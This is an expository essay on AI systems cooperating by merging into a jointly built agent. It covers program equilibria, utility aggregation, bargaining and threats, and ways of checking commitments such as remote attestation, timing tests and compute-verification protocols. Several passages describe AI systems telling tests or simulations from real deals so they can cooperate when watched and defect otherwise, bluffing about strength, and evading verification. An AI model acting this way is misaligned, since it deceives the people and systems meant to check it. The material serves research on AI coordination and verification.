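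Dai thought that reading programs and merging are equally powerful because systems that can read each other's programs would probably all adopt the same decision procedure, and machines that run the same procedure can count as a single machine spread over several places. In the 2009 discussion of Dai's post, Benja Fallenstein and a participant called cousin_it worked out a proof for two-player games, comparing the merge game, in which each player submits a plan and a fallback, with the game in which each submits a program.

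Programs can enforce anything that the merge game can. Each player writes its plan and its fallback into a program. The program plays its side of the plan if the other program has the same form and contains the same plan, and otherwise it plays the fallback. This gives the players the same payoffs as the merge game and the same reasons not to deviate.

Fallenstein believed the converse, that the merge game can enforce everything that programs can, but couldn't prove it, because a program might respond to another program's behaviour in complicated ways, and no general method can work out what an arbitrary program will do. cousin_it got around this by noting that a player can always submit a program that ignores its opponent and plays whatever guarantees its security level, so no program equilibrium can give a player less than that. The merge game can enforce every plan that gives each player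 at least its security level, which includes every program equilibrium.

Random choices complicated the argument, because two separate programs seem unable to share a single die roll as a joint agent can. Fallenstein found a way for them to do it. In the uneven deal from before, both players cooperate two-thirds of the time and only B cooperates the rest of the time. Each player puts a secret number, 0, 1 or 2, into its program. When the programs meet, they add the two numbers and take the remainder after dividing by 3. If the remainder is 0 or 1, both cooperate. If it is 2, only B does.

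If A picks its number at random, all three remainders are equally likely whatever B picks. For example, if B always picks 1, the remainder is 1, 2 or 0, depending on whether A picked 0, 1 or 2. So B can't improve its chances, and neither can A if B picks at random. The same method works with any number n in place of 3. This method made programs look stronger than merging until the participants widened the merge game to allow shared random choices.

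Dai pointed out that the trick works only if each player chooses a number before seeing the other's. If A publishes a program containing the number 1, B can pick 2. The sum is then 3, the remainder is 0, and B avoids the outcome it dislikes. Dai thought the programs would need a cryptographic method for generating a common random number that neither side could manipulate. A joint agent can avoid the problem by drawing the number itself after both sides have handed over their resources.

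Academic work reached similar results separately. Fortnow's *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* credits Kalai and colleagues with a folk theorem for shared random choices in a general model of commitment. To give simulating programs the shared randomness they lack, Cooper and colleagues suggest much the same trick as Fallenstein.

The proof seems sound, but it covers only which outcomes would be stable once the players had reached them, not which method needs fewer resources or is more likely to work. It also assumes that each player is bound by what it submits and that the other can see it. Real AI systems would have to arrange both conditions, and the methods start to differ in how they would do this.

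### Are two cooperating systems already one?

Another participant, Vladimir Nesov, questioned whether merging changes anything. Nesov argued that two interacting systems already form a single process spread over two machines, so a merger is just something that happens within that process. Dai replied that before a merger each machine runs its own program and controls its own resources, while afterwards one program that both sides chose controls everything. Nesov wasn't satisfied, and asked what "control" meant and how things would differ if one AI did whatever the other asked.

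The prisoner's dilemma suggests that a joint agent can achieve something direct cooperation cannot, because enforcement depends on which changes each party can make by itself. When A and B are separate, B can gain by changing its move from "cooperate" to "defect" while A's move stays the same. B can still do this if we merely describe the two systems as one process that produces a pair of moves. After an actual merger, neither party can change one move alone.

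By the same test, two systems bound to programs that read each other are already partly merged, because B can't switch to defecting without also changing what A does. So Nesov's picture supports Dai's conjecture for systems that have committed themselves, but it doesn't fit systems that have only exchanged promises.

Nesov also objected that two AIs might agree to merge and be wrong to do so. But Dai was only trying to replace courts, which enforce foolish contracts too.

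### What differs in practice

Reading another system's program is useful only if the system actually runs that program. Duclaux and colleagues studied players who can each swap their program for one that behaves differently but looks the same to the other player. They proved that if the players don't choose their programs at random, the only stable outcomes are those of the original game, where neither can read the other's program. In the prisoner's dilemma, that means mutual defection.

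If a system can distinguish a test on sample cases from a real deal, it can cooperate in the test and defect in the deal. Simulation has the same weakness, since a program that could detect that it was being simulated could cooperate in the simulation and defect outside it. The programs that Cooper and colleagues designed can't detect this, but it is much less clear that a capable AI system could be kept from finding out.

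If Tim Freeman's procedure is the only reliable way to show what program a system runs, both systems would have to go through it before they could trust their readings of each other. If they merge, they need to build only one machine. Dai therefore argued that merging is at least as plausible as program reading, since the same technology would make both possible.

A joint agent can also be easier to understand than the systems that build it, if its job is small. A machine that only divides computing time according to a fixed rule doesn't need to predict what either party will do, and its program could be short. Most of this advantage disappears in a full merger, because the new machine has to do everything its builders did and may be just as hard to understand.

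Neural networks might be able to use each other's internals without proofs. Todorov, ten Napel and Müller (2026), in *Parametric Open Source Games*, studied a model in which each player chooses a number instead of a program. A player's chance of cooperating depends on its own number and, to some degree, on the other's. Both then adjust their numbers step by step to increase their own payoffs. Starting near an even chance of cooperating, they move towards cooperation if each responds to the other's number more than half as strongly as to its own. (The threshold depends on the payoffs, and 1/2 is the value for the ones used here. Cooperating costs a player 1 and gives the other 2, so it pays if the other returns more than half of it.)

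But systems that can see inside each other do not automatically cooperate. When the players also had to learn how strongly to respond, and started with no response at all, they did not reliably learn to cooperate. The model also assumes that each player has full access to the other's parameters, so inspection is still needed.

Direct cooperation lets both systems survive and keep their own resources. But each also keeps the means to cheat if its commitment turns out to be weaker than it looked, and every update to either program makes its behavior uncertain again. A joint agent with a limited job falls between direct cooperation and a full merger, since both builders survive but can no longer take back what they gave it.

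The methods also differ in how different the two systems can be. Programs that cooperate only with copies need matching text. FairBot can deal with a program written in another language, but only if it can prove what that program will do. The simulating program can deal with a program that nobody understands, provided it can run an exact copy. A joint agent's builders don't have to resemble each other or understand each other's programs, but both have to understand the machine they build. If one builder is much less capable, the design can only be as complicated as that builder can check.

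## What goals should the joint agent be given?

In the merge game, the joint agent only had to carry out a plan that listed its moves. An agent that takes over everything its builders owned will meet situations that no plan covers, so the builders have to give it goals. Dai at first suggested that it maximise a weighted sum of its builders' utilities. That works in many cases, but in others one of the builders would refuse to build such an agent.

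### The weighted sum

A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, in such a way that the agent prefers whichever gamble has the higher average. A joint agent of the kind Dai had in mind maximises

w × (A's utility) + (1 − w) × (B's utility),

where the weight w is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much A counts. In the prisoner's dilemma from earlier, mutual cooperation scores 2w + 2(1 − w) = 2 whatever w is. If only B cooperates, the score is 3w, and if only A does, it is 3(1 − w). So the joint agent makes both sides cooperate as long as w is between 1/3 and 2/3. Above 2/3 it has B cooperate alone.

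The case for this formula rests on a theorem the economist John Harsanyi proposed in 1955. Suppose A, B and the joint agent all rank gambles by expected utility, and the joint agent is indifferent between two gambles whenever A and B both are. Then the joint agent's utility must be a weighted sum of theirs, plus a constant. Harsanyi's proof contained a mistake, according to *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026), but several later authors have proved the theorem in other ways.

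Critch and Russell (2017) reach a similar conclusion with a geometric argument in *Servant of Many Masters*. Each policy the joint agent could follow is a point on a graph, with A's expected utility on one axis and B's on the other. Because the agent can also choose between policies at random, the points fill a region with no dents in its edge. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy is better for one party without being worse for the other. Its point lies on the outer edge, where a straight line can touch the region without cutting through it. The policy therefore maximises a weighted sum of the two expected utilities, and the slope of the line gives the weights. Two parties who want a Pareto optimal policy will therefore choose one that maximises some such sum.

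The weights mean nothing by themselves, because utility has no natural unit. *Measure of Morality* (2025) explains that multiplying all of an agent's utilities by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to each, doesn't change the preferences they describe. If A doubled all its utilities, equal weights would then favour A, so the parties have to agree on units and weights together.

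### Two mergers that rational systems would refuse

Less than two months after proposing mergers, Dai (2008), in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, described two cases in which the weighted sum fails.

In one example, an AI wants to turn the universe into paperclips and another wants to turn it into staples. Each gets a utility of 1 if at least 60% of the accessible universe becomes its item, and 0 otherwise. At most one of them can succeed, and both could fail, for example by fighting a ruinous war or converting half the universe each, so they have something to gain from a deal.

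Suppose a paperclip AI and a staple AI build a joint agent that gives their goals equal weight. The agent would have a 95% chance of success if it made only paperclips and a 94% chance if it made only staples. It will make only paperclips, because tossing a coin between the two goals would lower its average chance of success to 94.5%. The staple AI can work this out beforehand, so it refuses to merge. If staples get slightly more weight, the agent makes only staples and the paperclip AI refuses. The two goals tie at one exact weight, but the agent is then indifferent between them, and neither AI could count on it to toss a fair coin.

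Both AIs need an agent that prefers a coin toss between their two goals to pursuing either goal for certain. No expected-utility maximiser has this preference, because the expected utility of the coin toss is the average of the two goals' utilities, which is never higher than the larger of them.

Dai's other case involves a disagreement about facts. Two AIs find a safe with a combination lock. They can try to open it the next day, and each attempt costs $1. Each AI values the contents at 3 and the best other use of the dollar at 2. Each is 90% sure of the combination, but their guesses differ. If they stay separate, each tries its own guess and expects 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, which is more than 2. If they merge into an agent that averages their beliefs, that agent gives each guess a 45% chance. An attempt is worth 0.45 × 3 = 1.35, which is less than 2, so the merged agent tries neither combination.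 Both AIs can foresee this, so they refuse to merge.

Dai concluded that standard decision theory was developed for individuals, and that AI systems that represent groups may need a broader idea of rationality. This conclusion may be too strong, since the parties can fix the problem in both cases while keeping most of the standard theory.

### Drawing the goal by lot

The paperclip and staple AIs can toss the coin before the joint agent has any goals. Both hand over their resources, a device they both trust makes the toss, and the new agent gets only the winner's goal. The agent is then an ordinary utility maximiser. Under this arrangement, paperclips have a 47.5% chance of success and staples 47%. More generally, the parties can bargain over several possible weightings of their goals and a probability for each, then draw one at random using those probabilities.

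This fits the geometric argument, which already lets the agent choose a policy at random before it starts. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) specifies that the agent makes this choice once and for all.

A lottery is useful only where the weights leave options tied. In the prisoner's dilemma, a draw between "only A counts" and "only B counts" would give each party 1.5 on average, less than the 2 each gets from mutual cooperation. In the uneven deal from earlier, A averages 7/3 and B averages 4/3. At w = 2/3 the joint agent scores 2 from mutual cooperation, 2 from having B cooperate alone, and 2 from every mixture of them. No weight makes it choose the mixture in the deal, so the parties would have to specify the odds separately. Critch suggests altering the utility functions slightly instead, so that the edge of the region curves and each weight picks out a single point.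 The joint agent's goals would then differ slightly from what the parties want.

The main drawback of a lottery is that the loser has a strong reason to back out if it still controls anything. Both AIs prefer the merger to war before the toss, but afterwards the loser knows that the joint agent will do nothing for it. The AIs therefore have to transfer their resources before the toss, and neither can have any way to influence the result.

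In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond objected that when two people have equal claims to a prize, a society might reasonably think it fairer to toss a coin than to simply give the prize to one of them. Harsanyi's formula cannot express this preference. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) lists Diamond's paper among the debates over equity that followed Harsanyi's theorem. The objection matters in practice for two AI systems, because the one that would lose without the coin toss can refuse to take part.

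### Treating beliefs as a kind of caring

A lottery doesn't open the safe. The weighted sum fails in this case because Harsanyi's theorem implicitly assumes that everyone uses the same probabilities. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) points out this assumption.

A participant in the discussion under *Self-modification as a game theory problem* proposed a way to give the parties the same probabilities without changing what either of them would do. Suppose an AI thinks a coin has a 90% chance of landing heads. It makes the same decisions as an AI that thinks the coin is fair but cares nine times as much about what happens if it lands heads. In symbols, if h and t are the utilities it gets after heads and tails,

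0.9 × h + 0.1 × t = 0.5 × (1.8 × h) + 0.5 × (0.2 × t).

In the safe example, suppose one of the two guesses must be right and whoever opens the safe keeps the contents. The joint agent gives each guess a 50% chance of being right. It multiplies A's gains by 1.8 if A's guess is right and by 0.2 if B's is. Trying A's guess is worth 0.5 × 1.8 × 3 = 2.7 to A, just as it was before the merger. Keeping the dollar is still worth 2 to A, since the factors 1.8 and 0.2 average to 1. So the joint agent spends A's dollar on A's guess and B's dollar on B's, and neither AI loses anything by merging.

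The trick fails if one party gives zero probability to something the other thinks possible, because caring more about a possibility can't make up for giving it zero probability. The participant answered that if it does happen, the joint agent should serve only the other party. A party that is certain it won't happen would accept this, but would lose everything if it were wrong.

Others in the discussion objected that the method is only a redescription, since nobody really cares more about heads, and that it doesn't help forecast how the coin will land. The method also requires someone to know the parties' utility functions, and one participant suspected that it would get messy once consequences depend on each other. The objection about forecasting seems right but limited, since the joint agent can keep separate forecasts. The method's real drawback is that evidence changes how much each party's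 gains count. If A's guess opens the safe, the joint agent from then on weights A's gains by 1.8 and B's by 0.2.

### Weights that follow the evidence

That shift is a general feature of efficient mergers. Critch proved that when two parties with different beliefs build a machine to act for them, every Pareto-optimal policy moves weight over time towards the party whose beliefs better predict what the machine observes. Desai, Critch and Russell published a later version of the result in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (2018), and built a simple agent of this kind to study its behaviour.

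In Critch's example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each gets a utility of 30 from the whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90% sure that it will look red to the robot and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. They could tell the robot to cut the cake in half, which gives each 20. Or they could tell it to give Alice the whole cake if it looks red and Bob the whole cake if it looks green. Each then expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this second option, which amounts to a bet on the colour.

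A robot with fixed weights can't carry out this policy. If Alice's weight is below 1/3, it always gives the cake to Bob. If her weight is between 1/3 and 2/3, it always cuts the cake in half, and if it is above 2/3, it always gives the cake to Alice. Critch also checked the ties at 1/3 and 2/3. Whatever the weights, at least one of Alice and Bob expects no more than 20.

The machine in Critch's theorem multiplies each party's starting weight by the probability which that party's beliefs gave to everything the machine has observed so far. It also uses each party's own beliefs to estimate how well an action would serve that party. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake looks red, their weights are in the ratio 0.9 to 0.1. Giving Alice the whole cake scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, halving it scores 20, and giving it to Bob scores 3, so Alice gets the cake. If each had been only 60% sure,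 giving Alice the cake would have scored 0.6 × 30 = 18 and the machine would have halved it, so small disagreements don't always lead to a bet. But the weights can shift quickly. After two observations to which Alice had given 90% each time and Bob 10%, the ratio is 81 to 1.

The proof uses an imaginary coin whose odds match the weights given to Alice and Bob. If it lands one way, the world works as Alice believes and her goals are the right ones to pursue, and if it lands the other way, the same is true of Bob's beliefs and goals. A policy is Pareto optimal for Alice and Bob exactly when it is the best policy for a single agent that doesn't know how the coin landed. As evidence arrives, this agent updates the probability of each outcome by the usual rules. Each outcome pairs one party's beliefs with that party's goals, so evidence that favours a party's beliefs also gives its goals more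 weight. If Alice and Bob have the same beliefs, no evidence can favour either outcome, so the weights stay fixed and the result reduces to Harsanyi's formula.

Letting the weights shift allows both parties to expect a gain, but they can't both be right. If the cake is equally likely to look red or green, each gets 15 on average from the bet, less than the 20 from sharing. Two overconfident AI systems could agree to stake nearly everything on a question that neither understands.

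A party that has lost its bets also has less reason to keep the deal. Critch and Russell note that such contracts might make negotiations more successful, provided the parties remain willing to honour them once the bets are settled. In a full merger the loser no longer has the means to object, but if the joint agent has only a limited job, the loser still exists separately and may withdraw whatever it can.

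The theorem also assumes that each party knows what the other believes and still disagrees. If Alice knows that Bob has seen something she hasn't, she should treat his beliefs as evidence rather than bet against them. Critch suggests that she might give up some of her weight in exchange for Bob's information, but leaves open how they would arrange this. The parties may also have reasons to misreport their beliefs.

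Weights can also drift because one party is more patient than the other. Suppose A values each year at 90% of the year before and B at 50%. If their weights are equal today, A will count 1.8 times as much as B next year and about 19 times as much in five years. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives* indicates that, to combine such goals consistently, an agent needs rewards that depend on history as well as on its present situation. An impatient party might gladly agree to this drift and have very little influence a few years later.

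### How the parties could set the weights

None of these results determines the starting weights. Critch points out that a machine that serves one party and ignores the other is also Pareto optimal. A party will reject any machine that gives it less than it could get with no deal, but this usually leaves many weights to choose from.

The best-known proposal for choosing among them is the Nash bargaining solution, which the mathematician John Nash published in 1950. It selects the deal that maximizes the product of the two parties' gains, where a party's gain is its utility under the deal minus its utility with no deal. Nash derived the rule from a few conditions. No other possible deal is better for both parties, a symmetrical situation gives both the same, and the answer doesn't change if someone rescales a party's utilities or removes options that the parties would not have chosen. Because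 rescaling doesn't change the answer, the rule doesn't need a common unit of utility.

Suppose A and B are dividing 100 units of computing time, and each party's utility is the square root of the number of units it gets, so each extra unit adds a little less utility than the last. Without a deal, they would fight and each end up with only 4 units, for a utility of 2. Their positions are identical, so each gets 50 units and their weights are equal.

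Now suppose A is better armed, so that a fight would leave A with 25 units, worth 5, and B still with 4 units, worth 2. An even split gives each a utility of about 7.07, so A gains 2.07 and B gains 5.07 compared with fighting, and the product of their gains is about 10.5. If A gets 64 units and B gets 36, their utilities are 8 and 6, their gains are 3 and 4, and the product is 12, the highest any split can give.

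The solution also gives the weights. When the product of the gains is at its highest, a small change that raises one party's gain by 1% lowers the other's by 1%, so the weights are in inverse proportion to the gains. Here A gains 3 and B gains 4, so A's weight is 4/7 and B's is 3/7. A joint agent with these weights would give A 64 units. A's unused weapons have raised its share from 50 units to 64.

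A threat helps under Nash's rule only if it would hurt the other side more than the side that makes it. B's earlier threat to "wreck" the prisoner's dilemma gains it nothing here, because both would get 0 without a deal. Their positions are still equal, so the Nash solution is for both to cooperate and get 2 each. But a party that could extort more has no reason to accept Nash's rule unless something forces it to.

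### Does pricing in war reward weapons?

The participants in the 2017 discussion disagreed about whether this dependence on what happens without a deal would itself cause conflict. Their main example was a benevolent AI that meets one that only wants paperclips. One participant argued that the two would merge immediately, with weights that reflect the predicted outcome of a war and everything both sides would lose in it. If the paperclip AI had a button that could destroy half of everything the other valued, the joint agent would, in this view, give paperclips more weight. The participant reasoned that if a war would destroy some amount of resources, it is better to merge and use half that amount for paperclips.

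Suppose there are 100 units of resources, each worth the same as the last, and the stronger AI would certainly win a war against the paperclip AI, but the war would destroy 20 units. The stronger AI would be left with 80. Merging saves the other 20, and if the AIs split those equally, the stronger AI's goals get 90 units and paperclips get 10. But if the paperclip AI could make the war destroy 60 units, the same rule would give paperclips 30. The paperclip AI would still be certain to lose, but its ability to do more damage would triple its share.

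An opponent in the discussion objected that giving a party more because it would be hard to defeat encourages it to become harder to defeat. This could start an arms race, which could turn into a war before anyone negotiated. Even a peaceful AI might spend resources on protecting its power supply from a rival it didn't trust, and the rival might do the same. The opponent compared making concessions to the paperclip AI to Britain's appeasement of Hitler. The reply was that the paperclip AI would not need to build anything, because the bargain would already reflect what an arms race would have led to.

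Which side is right depends on when the parties bargain. Go back to the 100 units of computing time, and suppose either party can spend 10 of them on weapons before the talks begin. If only A does, a fight would leave A with 25 units and B with 4, as before, but now only 90 units are left to divide. If both do, neither has an advantage and they divide 80 equally. The Nash solution then gives these shares, with A's first:

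| | B doesn't arm | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| **A doesn't arm** | 50, 50 | 31.5, 58.5 |
| **A arms** | 58.5, 31.5 | 40, 40 |

This is another prisoner's dilemma, so both arm and end up with 40 when they could have had 50. If they can make a binding deal before either has armed, they can foresee this outcome and agree to 50 each, as the optimistic side expected. If they meet later, or if each has to prepare for rivals it hasn't met yet, the weapons already exist and whoever built them gets more from the bargain. Systems developed in competing companies or countries would probably be in this second situation.

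Critch expects parties to seek a higher weight by exaggerating how well they could do without a deal. As an example of bluffing, one participant in the 2017 discussion said that North Korea had paraded wooden missiles. Participants also suggested that a weaker side might drag out the talks while it gained strength. The optimist conceded that bargaining between AI systems would probably involve "all sorts of deception tactics" and that almost nothing is known about how it would go, but still expected both sides to prefer bargaining to war.

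### Checking hidden strength

Secrecy creates the opposite difficulty, because a party may be stronger than it can safely show. This is Fearon's problem of private information, which the optimist proposed to solve with an agreed procedure for revealing secrets. In the example with the square roots, suppose A has a secret weapon that would leave it with 25 units after a fight, but B believes A would have only 4 and offers an even split. B could build a successor while A watches, programmed to give A 64 units if an agreed check confirms the weapon and 50 if it doesn't. A can then reveal the weapon without losing the advantage it provides. Alternatively, both could bind themselves to accept the result of a simulated war, or of a real war confined to 1% of the universe.

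Critics raised several difficulties besides the risk that discussing a secret advantage would reveal it. A's advantage might be a way to cheat on binding promises, in which case the check would depend on promises that A knows how to break. Another critic thought the parties would need a neutral arbiter with access to everything both sides knew and control over all the relevant resources, so they would have to build something like the joint agent before they could negotiate its goals. And a party confident in its secret might expect to lose less by fighting than through a long negotiation in which the other side could cheat.

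A commenter who knew Fearon's work suggested settling the matter with a model in which one player has a randomly drawn cost of war that only that player knows. That player could bargain, or make a demand and go to war if the other refused. In an earlier stage, both players could agree to reveal what they knew. If war still happened in equilibrium, the optimist would be wrong. The commenter guessed that a lack of information serious enough to make agents fight rather than bargain would also make them fight rather than agree to a check. Nobody in the discussion worked out the model, and the optimist doubted that it would settle much, since two AI systems might not agree on which game they were playing.

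A reliable check would stop bluffing, because a fake weapon, such as a wooden missile, would fail it. But it would not discourage arming. If a party knows it can prove its strength, and that the other side will make concessions for whatever strength it proves, it can be surer of benefiting from every real weapon it builds. The parties could agree to base the weights on what each had before anyone began to arm, but a party that has already armed would have no reason to accept.

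## How can each side check that the third agent is the one they agreed on?

Once A and B have agreed on the joint agent's goals, each has to make sure that the machine it hands its assets to will pursue those goals. Suppose they plan to pool A's data and B's computing time and let a joint agent divide the use of both equally. B must check four things before it hands over anything.

Each side has to check that the program does what the deal says. A program meant to divide time equally might contain a line that favours A's jobs whenever two requests arrive together. Each side also has to check that the machine is running that program, because A could load a different one after B approves it. The machine must also control the assets. If A keeps an administrator's password for the data, it can lock the joint agent out after the deal starts. Finally, each side has to check that the other hasn't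 prepared the surroundings in advance, for example by fitting a remote switch to the building's power supply. Leskelä raises this last problem for systems that redesign themselves to be readable, since even a complete inspection wouldn't reveal what such a system had changed in its environment beforehand.

B can examine the program by reading it or proving things about it, but needs evidence about the hardware to know which program is running. Control of the assets often depends on outsiders, such as a bank that decides whose instructions to accept. B can't be sure when it has finished searching the surroundings, because it has to think of everything A might have done.

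### Why a new machine is easier to check

In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, debated George Hotz, a programmer and hacker known as geohot. They disagreed about whether two superintelligent systems could cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. In *Yesterday I debated Eliezer Yudkowsky*, geohot (2023) was 99% sure that two complex systems with limited time could not. He accepted that simple programs like FairBot can, but couldn't see how systems made of "inscrutable weight matrices" would each prove how the other would act. He added that source code was the last thing he would show someone he was negotiating with.

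In the LessWrong thread *George Hotz vs Eliezer Yudkowsky AI Safety Debate*, one participant answered that the systems don't need to read each other. Each can write a separate program to negotiate for it and submit that program to an arena that reveals only the verdict. Both sides have a reason to submit programs that are easy to reason about, while the systems behind them can stay opaque. Even people could take part. Another participant replied that each system would submit a negotiator with no information about its real plans, collect as many concessions as possible and defect later. The first participant agreed that the main difficulty was getting everyone to respect the verdict.

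A joint agent can avoid that difficulty if it already holds the assets when it reaches its verdict, because it can then carry out the verdict without relying on anyone to comply. Being able to read the agent's program is therefore useful mainly when the agent also has real control of the assets.

The advantage of a new machine shrinks if the machine is a large neural network. Leskelä points out that people can't fully predict the behaviour of the worm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons, despite years of work with a complete map of their connections. A delegate that has different goals from its principal but is just as complex may be no easier to understand. The builders could train the delegate for one bargaining situation and let both sides watch. This would give both sides good evidence about where the delegate's behaviour came from, but less about what it would do in situations that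 training didn't cover. Carrying out a complicated deal would probably involve many such situations.

### Leskelä's list of commitment mechanisms

Leskelä wrote her survey for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies how conflict between AI systems could cause great harm. She looked for mechanisms that would work for many kinds of deal, not depend on a particular AI design, and use fewer resources than the deals are worth. She found none that clearly meets all three standards.

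The systems could make their own minds transparent. Early systems may be too opaque, but their successors might redesign themselves to be readable to help them make deals. Dividing a mind into modules may not be enough, since a system could use trustworthy modules in untrustworthy ways.

Systems that trust each other for different reasons could form a network. Suppose A trusts B because they share many components, and B trusts C because they have a long history together. A and C can then check their agreements through B, even if they can't read each other. This takes little effort, but it works only where such links exist.

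Simple automatic devices and irreversible investments can be easy for outsiders to understand. But such devices can't represent a complicated deal, and they can go wrong in situations their designers did not foresee. For example, unusual weather has brought nuclear powers close to launching weapons by mistake.

If the stakes grow over time, a record of honest dealings is only weak evidence that a system will stay honest. A system that plans to cheat at the decisive moment has good reason to be honest until then, so it can build the same record.

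### An arbitrator with more computing power than its clients

Leskelä's remaining proposal is the closest to a joint agent. Several systems of similar ability build an arbitrator with far more computing power than any of them has. They can't tell whether the others will keep their promises, but the arbitrator might be able to. Because they build it together and watch one another, each can be fairly confident that nobody has secretly biased it. Its only goal is to arbitrate. It has to keep growing because its clients will keep improving, and contributions from the systems that benefit could support its growth.

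Such an arbitrator could verify intentions or punish breaches. A verifier examines A before the deal and reports whether A intends to keep its promise. A punisher penalizes A if A breaks the deal. A punisher doesn't have to determine anyone's intentions, but it has to be strong enough to coerce every client, and Leskelä notes that a world with such a power no longer has several equal powers. She expects verification to be easier to accept, because the clients don't have to agree on a set of laws. They only have to expect to benefit from being able to make believable promises.

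A verifier may also help promises more than threats. A party that wants a deal will cooperate while the arbitrator checks the other side's sincerity, but the target of a threat has no reason to help prove the threat is real. Leskelä suggests that the founders could build in a few rules against using the arbitrator for extortion. Simple automatic devices lack this safeguard, because they suit destructive threats better than complicated trades.

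It's unclear how much more capable the arbitrator would have to be. People are far more intelligent than salamanders, but no person could predict a salamander's next action from a snapshot of its brain. An arbitrator would probably have to rely partly on indirect evidence, such as a client's origins, its past behaviour and small inconsistencies it failed to hide.

This would be expensive, and the arbitrator is worth paying for only if it adds more than it costs, not counting deals the clients would have kept without it. Suppose it costs them 100 a year, and they make 80 deals a year like the prisoner's dilemma, where mutual cooperation raises the total payoff from 2 to 4. The arbitrator adds 160 if the clients would have kept none of those deals without it, but only 80 if they would have kept half anyway because they expect to meet again. In the second case it loses money. *Trusted Third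 Parties are Security Holes*, an essay on digital security, similarly argues that building a trusted third party from scratch for a new security technology costs so much that designers do much better to reduce the need for one.

Leskelä's partial answer is that if the arbitrator is no longer worth maintaining because the clients have already made their most valuable commitments, it has probably done its job. It might be needed only during an unstable early period. AI companies could set one up themselves before their systems start dealing with each other.

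A joint agent that holds the assets has an easier task than this arbitrator, because it doesn't need to know A's intentions if A can no longer act on them. But A and B still have to check the joint agent itself, and several techniques could help.

### Trusted hardware

A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a computer that keeps a program and its data separate from everything else on the machine, including the operating system. Even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or change what is inside. Intel, AMD and ARM all make processors with some version of it.

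Suppose the joint agent is to run on a computer in A's data centre. A and B agree on a program, and each computes its hash, a short string that would almost certainly change if anyone altered the program. The processor loads the program into its protected area, computes the hash of what it loaded and signs it with a secret key the manufacturer built into the chip. B, which may be far away, checks the signature and compares the hash with its own. If the signature is valid and the hashes match, B has evidence that a genuine chip is running the agreed program. This procedure is called remote attestation.

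Schlegel and Sun (2025), in *Conditional Recall*, study how this hardware could be used to prove that a program has forgotten something. Buyers want to inspect information before paying for it, but once they have seen it they no longer need to pay. A program in a protected area could read the information, decide whether to buy it and, if it declines, delete what it read. Schlegel and Sun imagine rival generals who inspect each other's bases, negotiate as if they had fought the war, and then forget what they saw. This could solve a problem with Dai's fallback clause, under which A might have to put its private knowledge into a machine that B inspects. B could check the program that handles A's secrets without seeing the secrets.

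Forgetting can even benefit the party that forgets. Schlegel and Sun take an example from Dai in which the same customer visits a shop on two days. The customer would pay up to the same amount for an item each day, and the seller knows only that this amount is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. If the seller remembers who bought on the first day, some customers hold back to avoid a higher price on the second. In equilibrium, the seller charges 0.3 on the first day, then 0.6 to anyone who bought and 0.3 to anyone who didn't. The 40% of customers who value the item above 0.6 buy on both days and pay 0.9 in total. Another 30% buy only on the second day and pay 0.3. The seller earns an average of 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.45 per customer. A seller who can't remember charges 0.5 each day, and half the customers buy on both days, so the seller earns an average of 0.5 per customer.

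The hardware is practical enough for language models. Schlegel and Sun cite tests in which the protection slowed Nvidia's Hopper chips by no more than 7%. But attackers have extracted secrets from protected areas by observing the processor's cache timing, its memory access patterns, and its speculative execution, in which it starts work that may turn out to be unnecessary. Attestation also shows only which program is running, not whether the program is fair or whether A has given up its password. And B has to trust whoever made the chip, which is a serious problem if A made it or has influence over the manufacturer.

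### A test against the clock

A commenter in the thread about the Hotz–Yudkowsky debate proposed a test that doesn't depend on a manufacturer's key. Alice wants to know that Carol's computer is running a certain program directly, without a simulator in between that would let Carol watch or alter it. Alice designs a package of code that unpacks itself in ten seconds on Carol's exact type of processor, then generates a secret and uses it to start an encrypted conversation with Alice.

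If the fastest known simulator would need 20 seconds and the reply arrives after 10.5, Alice can conclude that Carol ran the code on the real hardware, had altered chips made, or can simulate the processor faster than anyone thought possible. In the first case, Alice shares a secret with a program she chose, running on a machine she has never touched. The commenter imagined two AI systems using this method to prove that they had deployed the third agent they designed together.

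The test requires very detailed knowledge of the processor, which advanced AI systems might well have. Its weakness is the 20-second figure, because Alice has to know the fastest hardware Carol could own, and Carol has a good reason to hide it. This is the same problem that secret strength causes in bargaining. Another participant objected that rebel AI systems would be running on whatever machines they could get, with neither secure hardware nor a neutral party to rely on. The timing test reduces the need for secure hardware, but only between parties that know roughly what each other's computers can do.

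### Checking without a shared chip

Even the best commercial hardware may not be trustworthy enough for rival governments. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, assumes that each side may have corrupted any chip it made. A saboteur can alter a chip just by changing the distribution of impurities in the silicon, which is nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. Researchers in nuclear arms control spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and got no further than extremely simple chips.

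The design therefore lets each side rely on its own computers, and requires both to trust only simple optical parts. An optical splitter, which copies a signal from one cable to two, can be just strands of glass fused together, so inspectors can examine it with a microscope. Suppose B wants to check what A's data centre is doing. The procedure runs as follows:

1. Small devices on the network cables compute hashes of all the traffic that enters or leaves A's AI servers. They send B only the hashes, while A keeps the data.
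2. A splitter gives A the same output that B receives, so A can recompute the hashes and confirm that the devices are not leaking anything else.
3. B later picks some hashes at random. A has to produce the matching data inside a sealed room in its own facility, and fails the check if the data is missing or doesn't match.
4. In that room, A's computer and B's computer each repeat the original computation and test whether it followed the rules. Only a result on which both agree leaves the room.

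Random checks can deter cheating even if they cover few of the records. If B checks 1% of the records and A's cheating would leave traces in only one, A has a 1% chance of being caught. If it would leave traces in 300, the chance is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. A can expect to lose by cheating if the chance of being caught, multiplied by the loss that follows, is greater than the gain.

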